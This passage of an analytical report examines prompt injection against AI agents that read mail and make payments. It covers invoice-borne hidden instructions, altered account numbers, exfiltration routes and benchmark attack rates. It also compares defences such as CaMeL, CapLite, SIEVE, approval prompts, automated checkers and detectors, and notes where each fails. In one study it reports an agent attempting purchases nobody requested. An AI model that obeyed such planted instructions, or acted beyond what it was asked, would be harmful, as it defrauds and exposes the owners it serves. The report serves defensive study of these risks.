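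This attack works even if the assistant can't send, pay or delete anything. The assistant only has to describe the email as trustworthy, and the owner may well trust a summary more than a stranger. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs considers a summariser that can send emails or approve requests a much more serious target. The possible loss is surely larger in that case, but removing an assistant's tools doesn't make its summaries safe to believe.

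Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it described was. It also described an invoice email with instructions for a summarising model to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino reports no victims of either.

### From attempts to harm

An instruction in an email does damage only if the email gets through the filter, an agent reads it and obeys the instruction, and the agent has permission to do something the attacker can use. The counts so far cover little more than the start of this sequence, and each omits a good deal even there.

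| Source | Where it looked | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Archived public web pages | Mail, most social media, pages behind a login, unusual wording |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one web snapshot, plus two search engines | The same places, and any instruction without one of the listed phrases |
| Microsoft | Mail passing through its filters | Instructions that don't leave the trace it searched for |
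| Sublime Security and Barracuda | Mail they examine for customers | Other people's mail, and attacks their products take for harmless messages |

The gap in social media coverage could matter a great deal. Google says people have already seen prompt injections on social media, and it plans to study them separately. The demonstrated attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser began with a stranger's comment on X, which Common Crawl mostly can't access.

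Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims at a handful as of May. The low figure is more believable because Darktrace sells mail security and would gain from a higher one. The true number is probably higher, because a company that paid one of the October invoices might well have attributed it to ordinary fraud.

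Even so, the sceptical reading fits the evidence better for now. Criminals are trying prompt injection, and there is some sign that they are trying it more, but the million-message campaigns were ordinary phishing in disguise. Nobody has shown that criminals use prompt injection routinely, successfully and on a large scale.

Bertiger and Wescott give two explanations for this. They say that few people yet have an agent managing their mailbox, which would mean that attacks will follow once more people do. They also suggest that a leading reason the headline type is so rare is that developers now build in defences against it from the start. If that were the main reason, attacks might stay rare even as agents spread. The laboratory results make the first explanation more likely, since a well-written email still took over most of the agents that researchers tried it on.

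Companies that run both mailboxes and assistants, such as Microsoft and Google, could settle much of this. When they identify an email as hostile after delivery, they could check whether an assistant had already read it, what prompted it to, and what it did next. Neither company appears to have published such data.

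## Tests of isolation, delayed reading and content cleaning on AI agents

Suppose the removal firm has moved the office and now emails an invoice for $4,200, payable within 14 days, with its bank details in an attached PDF. The owner's agent can read mail, search company records and make payments. Developers have built versions of all three older defences for agents, and this invoice is a fair test of them because the owner wants it, knows the sender, and expects it to contain a request.

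An attacker who could alter the invoice might add an instruction to make a second payment, change only the account number, or add a false statement that the agent repeats in its summary, such as that the owner has already approved an extra charge. Most published tests cover only the added instruction.

### AgentDojo

Many of these tests use the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent does simulated jobs involving office software, a bank, a chat service and travel bookings, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses a version that combines 97 jobs with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked cases. Researchers report how many jobs the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

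Task completion rates under attack can understate how well an agent performs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill, so no agent could have paid it correctly. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) note in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that the benchmark also concentrates on attacks that make the agent use a tool without authorisation. They know of no comprehensive benchmark for attacks that change a detail of an authorised action, such as an account number.

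### Isolation

#### A reader without tools

BlastDoor isolates the code that parses a message. An agent can do the equivalent by having one model read the invoice and another act on it. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern" and explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model receives the owner's request and can use tools, but never reads the email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, so it can't pay anybody, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

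The privileged model still needs the amount and the account number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes two ways to pass them from the quarantined model. The system can restrict what the quarantined model may return, for example to a number, so that it cannot return a sentence. It can also store the answer in a variable, which the privileged model passes to the payment tool without seeing its contents.

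This stops the invoice from adding a second payment, but the quarantined model could still return the attacker's account number. The privileged model would then send the legitimate payment to the attacker. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) makes the general point that restricting the type of answer doesn't help when the false value has the permitted type.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. With the removal firm's invoice it would work roughly as follows:

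1. The owner asks the agent to pay this week's invoice from the removal firm.
2. The privileged model turns the request into a short program before any model has read the invoice. The program finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes one payment.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It uses the quarantined model to extract the two values, and labels both as having come from the email. Anything the program calculates from them gets the same label.
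4. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a rule that money may go only to accounts the company already trusts. If the account isn't one of them, the owner has to approve the payment.

The fixed program prevents the invoice from adding a step, and the labels stop an unknown account number from reaching the payment tool unnoticed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes these as separate protections, the first against an attacker who chooses the agent's actions and the second against one who supplies the data for them.

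Somebody has to write the rules, though, and Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also shows that labels are not enough for every plan if they follow data but not the decisions a program makes. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the agreed balance once the firm confirms that the job is finished. The amount and the account both come from company records, so neither has a suspicious label, but whether the agent pays still depends on an email.

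#### What repeat tests found

Willison quotes the DeepMind researchers' claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Two groups have since run it on other models. Xu and colleagues used 15 open-weight models, most of them small. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes results for three models that OpenAI and Google run on their own servers.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Jobs completed, undefended | Jobs completed, CaMeL |
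|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 downloadable models, average | 16.7% | 0.14% | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

The completion figures are for jobs without an attack. CaMeL's security held up on the downloadable models, where only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model. But the agents failed at many more of their ordinary jobs. Those failures also make the security figures look slightly better than they are, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked.

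Many of the failures happened because the models couldn't write working programs, not because CaMeL blocked anything suspicious. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of the final programs would not run, and one model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time. Each failure led to up to ten repair attempts, so CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Larger models should write better programs, but the results for the three hosted models suggest that greater size solves only part of the problem. All three are among their makers' cheaper models, though, and the strongest current models may do much better.

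CaMeL also has to write code that handles tool output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a payment service or a calendar, but describing output in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) concludes that researchers had so far applied plan-first designs only in simple settings with a few well-defined actions.

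Xu and colleagues propose a stricter design, CapLite, in which the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or other decisive detail does not appear in the user's request. The design doesn't rely on the model to write a program or a security policy. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 cases. The agents completed 28.1% of ordinary jobs, slightly more than with CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

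Under this rule, the owner would have to type the removal invoice's amount and account number into the request, or confirm them when the agent asks, which is most of the work of paying the bill. The rule also doesn't protect the agent's written answer. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 AgentDojo cases from the attack count because the attacker only wanted to put a sentence in the answer, which CapLite doesn't try to prevent. So a false claim in the invoice about an approved charge could still reach the owner through a summary.

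#### What an ordinary sandbox misses

An engineer could also run the whole agent in a conventional sandbox. That would help against flaws in the code that extracts text from the PDF, but not against a fraudulent payment, because the owner has allowed the agent to use the payment service. The ShadowLeak attack likewise used access that the owner had granted.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to use an entire email service grants too much access, and favours permissions that cover one action on one object for a limited time. Even permissions that narrow may not be enough. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, gives the example of a bill that contains the supplier's genuine account and an instruction to send a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same permitted tool, in the same order, with details from the same document,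 so a sandbox has no basis for allowing one and stopping the other.

Sandboxes are also awkward for agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its programming agent's sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent that handles mail and payments needs the network for almost everything it does.

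#### An invoice that nobody has asked about

CaMeL and CapLite both start from a request. If the invoice arrives overnight and the agent handles it at once, the agent has only a standing instruction to start from, perhaps to deal with supplier invoices.

A planner could still write a program from that. Like a careful accounts department, the program might extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's records, compare the bill with the agreed quotation, and queue the payment. This should work for the kinds of email the owner expected, as long as the sensitive details come from records and not from the message.

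Plan-first designs don't work for an instruction such as "deal with my mail". The next message might be an invoice, a complaint or a request to change a delivery date, and the agent can't choose the right steps until it has read it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a milder case, in which the user asks the agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The untrusted email has to determine the action, which plan-first designs are meant to prevent. According to the paper, the "deepest open problem" in the area is which of these tasks can be secured at all.

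The usual answer is to ask the user. Under CapLite's rule, an agent working from a general instruction would have to ask the owner about every payment, because the instruction contains no amounts or account numbers. Every AgentDojo task begins with a user's request, so the good security results for CaMeL and CapLite don't show how either would perform on mail that an agent handles as it arrives.

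### Delay

#### Reading on request

The simplest delay is for the agent not to read the invoice until the owner mentions it. This helps little with the invoice, because the owner will eventually ask the agent to read it. Delay helps more against messages the owner would never have chosen, provided the agent waits for the owner to choose a message rather than just ask about a related subject.

Delayed reading also helps AI agents in a way ordinary software never needed, because the owner's request gives a plan-first design a specific task to plan from. If the owner asks the agent to pay the removal firm, the plan can rule out a second payment before the agent opens the email, whereas a standing instruction to deal with mail rules out almost nothing. Reading on request and isolation are therefore stronger together than their separate test results suggest, though the benefit depends on how specific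 the request is.

#### Holding back unknown senders

An agent could read mail from known senders as it arrives and hold the rest for the owner to look at. Google Calendar offers a similar choice for invitations. The agent would read the removal firm's email immediately, because the owner has corresponded with the firm, but would hold the first invoice from a new supplier.

A sender gate fails when the attacker controls an account that the owner trusts. If a criminal takes over the removal firm's mailbox, the altered invoice comes from the right address. Criminals also impersonate people the owner knows, as in the October invoice fraud, so the gate would need to verify the sending account, though even that would not establish who wrote the message. How much the gate would help depends on the share of hostile mail that comes from first-time senders, which only companies that see the mail could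 count.

Google advises users of its Gemini assistant to be careful with shared content from unknown senders. This is good advice, but it relies on users to screen the content.

#### Asking before consequential actions

An agent can also read the invoice immediately but ask the owner before it pays. This delays the action, not the reading, and it is the most thoroughly tested kind of delay. The experiments differ widely in how often people stopped something harmful:

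| Experiment | What people saw | Harmful actions they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, standing rules | Prompts wherever the user's own rules required them | 39.6%, including actions that rules blocked |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A short description of the next action | 45.0% |
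| Yan, a prompt for every action | A plain description of the action | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best design | The original instruction, the history and the combined effect | 75.8% |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with its own automated checker, and commands are harder to read than a request to pay an invoice. Still, the decline within sessions is direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many harmless requests.

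In real use, the company's customers approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because most prompts probably deserve approval. Customers also reject 39% of the same agent's plans, perhaps because people think harder about fewer, larger decisions. But a plan also gives them more reasons to object, including taste.

Other evidence fits with fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

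*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better permission prompt helps. In one example, which also involves supplier invoices, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt suggests a problem.

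Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full history reduced it to 32.5%. The best design presented the same facts in a way that stated their combined effect, which reduced it to 24.2%. Only 20 people used each design, so this last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall decline is more convincing. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the best design, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

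For the removal invoice, a useful approval prompt would therefore tell the owner that the account number came from the email and differs from the one used for the last payment. CaMeL's labels record where the number came from, so isolation could help the owner make better-informed approvals as well as reduce how many are needed.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. No attacker was involved, but the agent attempted seven actions nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who wrote standing rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but stopped fewer of the unwanted actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back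 to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

Differences in the tasks explain some of the spread in the table. Hossain and colleagues' participants knew that reviewing was their job, and half of what they reviewed was unsafe. An owner approving real invoices might see one fraudulent payment in several hundred. That situation is closer to Anthropic's experiment, so asking the owner to approve every payment would probably protect them poorly.

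#### Letting software do the checking

Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers faced. It judges each action using only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without access to the files or web pages the agent has read. This isolates the checker from that content, so text in an invoice could mislead the agent but could not reach the checker directly.

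In an earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic also hired an outside company to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded with the checker on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without it, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. OpenAI's equivalent provides better evidence that a checker helps, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automated review. All these tests involved programming agents, and researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

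### Cleaning

#### Invisible text, plain text and links

A cleaning tool for agents could start by removing anything in the invoice that a person wouldn't see. The owner and the model would then read the same document, and the owner would have some chance of noticing an odd instruction. This should remove a hidden instruction like the one in the October invoices, but it wouldn't remove a visible instruction or an altered account number.

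Reducing the invoice to plain text goes further, by discarding its formatting, pictures and active links. If a tool converts the document before removing invisible text, the model can't tell the hidden words from the visible ones. Conversion may even make the model more likely to follow planted instructions, since it loses clues about what is a heading, a quotation or a comment. In the study of instructions on real web pages, small models followed them most often when they received the page as plain text.

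Link filtering works for AI agents much as it does in ordinary mail software. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini doesn't load pictures from outside addresses in its answers, which closes the route that EchoLeak used to get data out. Gemini also removes links that Google's safe-browsing service flags as suspicious. The picture rule is sound because software can recognise an outside address without understanding the message, but the rule can't stop a payment the agent is permitted to make.

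#### Extracting only the fields

The closest equivalent to file rebuilding is to take a few fields from the invoice and discard the rest. Yu and colleagues tested a version of this. Before the agent uses a tool, a model specifies what data the tool should return, in what format and with what plausible values. After the tool runs, the model extracts only the data that fits. For the removal invoice, this might be an amount, a due date and an account number.

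Some jobs, such as summarising an email, need a whole passage. For these, the researchers added a second step that gives the text to a model and checks whether it tries to use a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that caused this. They tested the two steps together on AgentDojo. The table shows the results against their strongest attack, along with task completion when there was no attack.

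| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, cleaned | Jobs completed, undefended | Jobs completed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Cleaning stopped nearly all the attacks, but the number of jobs Qwen3-32B completed fell by almost half. The drop was smaller with extraction alone, when the model completed 63.9% of its jobs. The second step sometimes deleted information that the agent needed because it misclassified ordinary data as an instruction. This is a risk with invoices, where "please pay within 14 days" is both a request for action and the reason for sending the invoice.

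Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a false value in the right field. In their example, a user wants to pay a doctor, and a hostile text supplies the wrong email address for that doctor. The address has the correct format, so extraction passes it on. A false account number on the invoice would get through the same way.

#### Checking the action instead of the text

SIEVE checks the agent's proposed actions and leaves the invoice unchanged. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the owner's request into a graph of expected actions and the source of each detail. Ordinary code approves an action that clearly matches the graph. If the action doesn't match or the match is unclear, a model judges whether the request justifies the action, then approves it, blocks it or asks the owner.

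CaMeL does not let an email add a step to the program, whereas SIEVE allows a new step if a model rates it as reasonable. SIEVE's guarantee is therefore weaker, but the agent can finish more work. On AgentDojo, with the DeepSeek-V3.1 model, SIEVE reduced average attack success from 12.0% to 0.34%, and the agent still completed 87.6% of ordinary jobs, compared with 89.7% undefended. This model is larger than most of those in the CaMeL tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference in completion between the two systems is due to their design.

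Liang and colleagues also tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, as it does with an invoice. With SIEVE, attack success fell from 33.1% to 5.9%, and the agent completed 97.5% of jobs when there was no attack. Under attack it completed 43.8%, slightly fewer than the undefended agent, so SIEVE often prevented the harm but the agent still didn't finish the owner's job.

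All 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE on AgentLure worked by completely replacing instructions in an email, calendar entry or other document that the user had asked the agent to follow. This left no genuine instructions for comparison. Liang and colleagues conclude that only outside evidence could settle such a case, and that even the user might not recognise the real instructions.

#### Detecting hostile email

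A detector tries to recognise hostile emails and keep them away from the agent. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained detectors on data that included emails from the LLMail-Inject contest. They found that the usual way of testing overstated how well their detector worked. When they mixed emails from both rounds of the contest, it had an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 at predicting which emails would get past the contest's defences. The score fell to 0.46 when they trained it on the first round and tested it on the second. F1 combines the share of the emails it should flag that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

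False alarms were also a serious problem. One detector flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts that contain suspicious-looking words. Training it on similar harmless texts reduced that share to 0.6%. The set is deliberately difficult, so neither figure shows how often the detector would flag harmless ordinary mail.

The researchers then combined several detectors with a check on whether an email asked for an action that the user hadn't requested. At a setting that flagged 2% of the difficult harmless texts, the system had an F1 score of 0.73 on one collection of attacks but caught only 2.3% of the attacks in another. A more sensitive setting caught every attack in the second collection but flagged 28% of the harmless texts. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to judge each text caught 75% of those attacks and flagged only 1.5% of the harmless texts. Attackers who tailor their text to the defence do somewhat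 better against both SIEVE and this kind of detector.

Hashmi and colleagues tested detectors on collections of text rather than in a working agent, so their results don't show how many harmful actions a detector would prevent. But the results do suggest that a detector is a poor choice as the only defence for an agent that reads every invoice on arrival.

#### Google Workspace

Google combines most of these methods in Workspace, its office and mail service. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the setup as of April. Fixed rules cover user confirmation, link cleaning, and which tools the assistant may use one after another. Google also uses trained classifiers to look for hostile instructions and trains Gemini to ignore them. Gavish notes that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user.

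Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence on and then off, and compares the results, which is close to the testing outsiders would want. But Gavish does not publish the attack success rates, the false-alarm rates or the effect on completed work. The only percentage in the account is a 75% increase in the production of artificial test data. Google's 2025 description says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but it also gives no rate for prompt injection.

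According to Google's help page, if one email in a batch looks malicious, Gemini may leave it out of a summary or refuse to use any of the emails. The second defence is safe, but one stranger's message could then deprive the user of the whole morning's summary.

#### Why ordinary meaning has no specification

A file-rebuilding tool can check a picture against the rules of its format without knowing who sent the picture or why.

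A tool can check part of an invoice this way, by requiring that the amount is a number, the date exists and the account number has the right length. These checks don't establish whether the account belongs to the removal firm. The sentence "our bank details have changed" may be true, because firms do change banks, but a fraudster would write the same sentence. A list of permitted words can't separate the honest email from the fraudulent one, because the difference lies in facts outside the email.

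A tool also can't simply remove instructions, because business mail consists largely of requests. When a request is harmful, it is usually because the sender has no authority to make it or the owner wouldn't agree to it. Whether either is true depends on the two companies' relationship and agreements, which no general specification could contain.

Cleaning works to the extent that the owner can replace free-form text with data a program can check. For example, if the company's records hold the agreed price and the firm's account number, the agent could take only an invoice number from the email and look up everything else. This is safe because the agent ignores nearly all of what the stranger wrote, but it also means the agent can't handle a message that tells the owner something new.

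### How much of each defence carries over

| Defence | What transfers | What does not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional sandbox | Protection against flaws in the code that parses the file | Protection against misuse of permitted tools | Design, and disclosed attacks that used permitted functions |
| Two models | The reader can't act | A false value of the permitted type still gets through | Analysis of the design |
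| CaMeL's fixed plan and labels | An email can't add steps, and data from it stays marked | Needs a request, written rules and known tools; many jobs fail | Repeat tests in Xu and colleagues and *AutoDojo* |
| Reading on request | Messages the owner never picks out stay unread | Little gain for wanted mail or requests to read everything | Retrieval and memory experiments; no direct test of the owner choosing each email |
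| Holding back unknown senders | Strangers' mail waits | No help if an attacker controls a trusted account | Design, and individual fraud cases |
| Asking before acting | The owner can stop a payment | Attention fades, and short prompts omit the evidence | People stopped 14–76% of harmful actions in tests by Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues and Yan |
| Removing invisible text and formatting | The owner and the model read the same words | Visible instructions and false statements remain | Design; one web study suggests that plain text can increase obedience |
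| Filtering links and pictures | Closes some routes for stolen data | Permitted actions remain available | Google describes it but gives no rates |
| Extracting fixed fields | Discards most of the stranger's text | False values in the right format; jobs that need the full text | Attack success of 0.5% or less in Yu and colleagues, with large losses of completed work |
| Checking actions against the request | Catches many actions the owner didn't ask for | Can't verify instructions that an attacker has fully replaced | Attack success of 0.34% and 5.9% on two benchmarks in Liang and colleagues |
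| Detecting hostile email | Can screen mail before an agent reads it | Weak on new kinds of attack; false alarms | Text collections in Hashmi and colleagues, no live agent |

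## What products do by default, and the arguments for and against automatic reading

An owner needs these defences only if the agent reads strangers' mail, which depends partly on how the vendor sets the agent up. In the main products of late 2026, the agent can't read a mailbox until the owner connects it. Google's agent then waits for the owner's instructions, whereas OpenAI's newest one looks through connected apps whenever nobody is using the agent.

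### How current agents start reading

In May 2026, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on Google's computers and, according to Duke University's summary of the launch, keeps working when the owner's laptop is off. An owner can tell it, for example, to watch the inbox for messages from a school and put any deadlines in the calendar. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, as of August 2026, Spark can't use Gmail until the owner has connected Google's office services to Gemini. The owner then creates schedules, which are standing instructions that run at a set time or in response to an event.

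Google designed Spark to ask before it sends a message, buys something, submits a web form or changes the owner's data. In an unusually frank warning, Google explains prompt injection, gives examples such as private emails ending up on a public website, and concedes that the safeguards don't guarantee protection. It calls the owner's active supervision the most important protection, although Spark's appeal is that it works while the owner is away. Google also warns that an owner who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive, which for many people would rule out scheduled tasks that use their mailbox.

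OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the memory experiment, leaves most decisions to whoever installs it. Mail can reach it through a hook, a connection the owner configures so that an outside event starts the agent. In the documentation, OpenClaw's developers treat everything a hook delivers as untrusted content, even from the owner's own mail system. They recommend a strong model, few tools and a sandbox, and tell owners to leave the protections for outside content on except during brief debugging. They also recommend keeping web search and browsing off unless the agent needs them.

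This is good advice, but it protects only owners who read it and know how to follow it. The guidance also assumes that one trusted person, or a group of people who trust each other, controls each OpenClaw installation. Even if only those people give the agent orders, a mailbox is full of text from everybody else. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* points out that the agent constantly handles untrusted input in normal use.

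OpenAI offers two ways for an agent to start by itself. One is a ChatGPT task, created by the user, that runs when a new Gmail message arrives. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* gives the example of updating a presentation whenever feedback comes in by email. According to OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, from around the start of December 2026, ChatGPT may take "low-risk actions" during the task without asking, unless another setting overrides this. Sensitive actions may need approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews them.

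Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, need less instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Each has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. When its owner isn't using it, a dot does what OpenAI calls proactive research. It reads the connected apps with read-only tools and "looks for ways to help in the background", according to an OpenAI account quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), an essay on another vendor's blog.

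So an owner who connects a mailbox to a dot doesn't have to write a rule about new mail. This is the clearest case of automatic ingestion among these products. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. They were at first available only on expensive plans, but Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December.

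OpenAI's advice for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, fits badly with this. OpenAI tells users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything" and warns that its safeguards against prompt injection and other dangers don't eliminate all risks. Dots have additional checks, which may justify more trust, but when an instruction is general, those checks still have little to compare an action with.

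| Agent | How it gets access to mail | What starts the reading | What happens before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | The owner connects it | A time or event the owner has chosen | Asks before sending, buying or changing data |
| OpenClaw | The owner configures it | A new email, if the owner has set up a hook | Depends on the owner's settings |
| ChatGPT tasks | The owner connects it | A new email that matches the owner's task | Low-risk actions go ahead; others may need approval |
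| OpenAI dots | The owner connects it | The dot looks for ways to help when idle | Asks before sensitive actions |

At the time of the EchoLeak attack in 2025, the model in Microsoft's Copilot read mail only after the employee asked a question. *Connected isn't constant*, a guide to when assistants look at mail, quotes Microsoft documentation from May 2026 in which a preview feature called Enhanced personalization is on by default for business customers. Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's mail and photos, was off by default when it launched in January. Neither setting shows whether an agent reads new mail as it arrives, and it is unclear what Microsoft's newer agents do.

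Meta's defaults are unclear too. Meta had released its Muse agent by early October, when *Hold Off on Muse*, a security podcast (Parker, 2026), advised people to wait before using it. We can't tell from that advice what makes Muse start reading or what it may do without asking.

### The case for reading first

People don't ask about events they don't know about or tasks they have forgotten. Suppose an airline cancels a morning flight at 3 a.m. and emails the passenger. An assistant that reads the email on arrival can sound an alarm while other flights still have seats, but one that waits for a question can't help unless the passenger wakes up and asks. Reynar relays a less urgent example from OpenAI, in which an early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved.

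Similarly, a fraud warning has to reach people before they pay, but those who most need one won't ask whether an email is genuine because they don't suspect it.

Mail filters have always read messages before anyone asks, and hardly anybody wants them to stop. If no software could process a message until its owner asked, people would have to sort the spam and malware themselves, which would surely harm more of them than prompt injection has so far.

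Having a person read unaided is not very safe either. The October invoice fraud included a false story for the financial controller as well as an instruction for the agent. In Anthropic's experiment with coding sessions, people stopped far fewer of the dangerous commands than an automated checker did. The experiment covered commands rather than emails, but most people have sometimes read their fiftieth message of the day less carefully than their first.

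Waiting may also improve safety less than it seems to, because the agent will read the same emails a few hours later if its owner asks for a summary of everything new.

Nearly all of these arguments support letting an agent read automatically, but few support letting it act on its own. A spam filter reads everything but can only sort it. An agent needs permission only to notify the owner about the flight, or to attach a label warning of fraud. The exception is rebooking the flight, because the last seat may be gone by the time the owner wakes up and approves. This is a good reason to let an agent act alone, but the owner could grant a narrow permission, such as rebooking with one airline up to a price limit.

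An agent's permissions also determine whether it makes up for human error or adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudulent invoice fools the owner 5% of the time and the agent 5% of the time, independently. If the agent can only warn, and the owner heeds its warnings, the fraud succeeds only when both are fooled. That happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, a twentieth of the owner's risk without the agent. If either can pay alone, the fraud succeeds when at least one is fooled, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, nearly double the owner's risk without the agent. The 0.25% figure is optimistic, though, because an owner who gets a reassuring summary may stop checking.

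### The case against

In *Agentic Email*, the software developer Martin Fowler argues that direct access to a mailbox gives an agent all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He also worries that an attacker who controls a mail agent might take over the user's other accounts, because many services send password resets by email.

Fowler wrote in February 2026 that no major break-in through such agents was known, and acknowledged that the worry might be alarmist. This is a judgement about what attackers will do next, and the October campaigns support it only a little.

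The trifecta is an argument about permissions more than timing, since an agent that waits for a request can still have all three elements.

Removing the third element is difficult. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches, so private details may leave the mailbox even if the agent can't send mail. The harm is limited because the search goes to a search service, not to an attacker. But a read-only tool restricts only what an agent can change, and the agent may still have other ways to reveal what it has read.

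Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, raised a different objection, about privacy, at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. An agent that books a concert and tells the owner's friends about it needs access to the owner's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app. Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but the agent has to read the decrypted text, and Whittaker said it would almost certainly send the data to a cloud server for processing.

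This objection still applies if the agent can't act, because the reading itself is the harm. The reading also affects the friends, who chose an encrypted app and never agreed to the agent. The objection assumes that the agent has broad access and processes messages off the phone, so it would be weaker against a model that ran on the device and kept nothing. It is also weaker for ordinary email, because mail providers already process the text. Waiting for a request would reduce the harm, because the agent would see one conversation instead of all of them.

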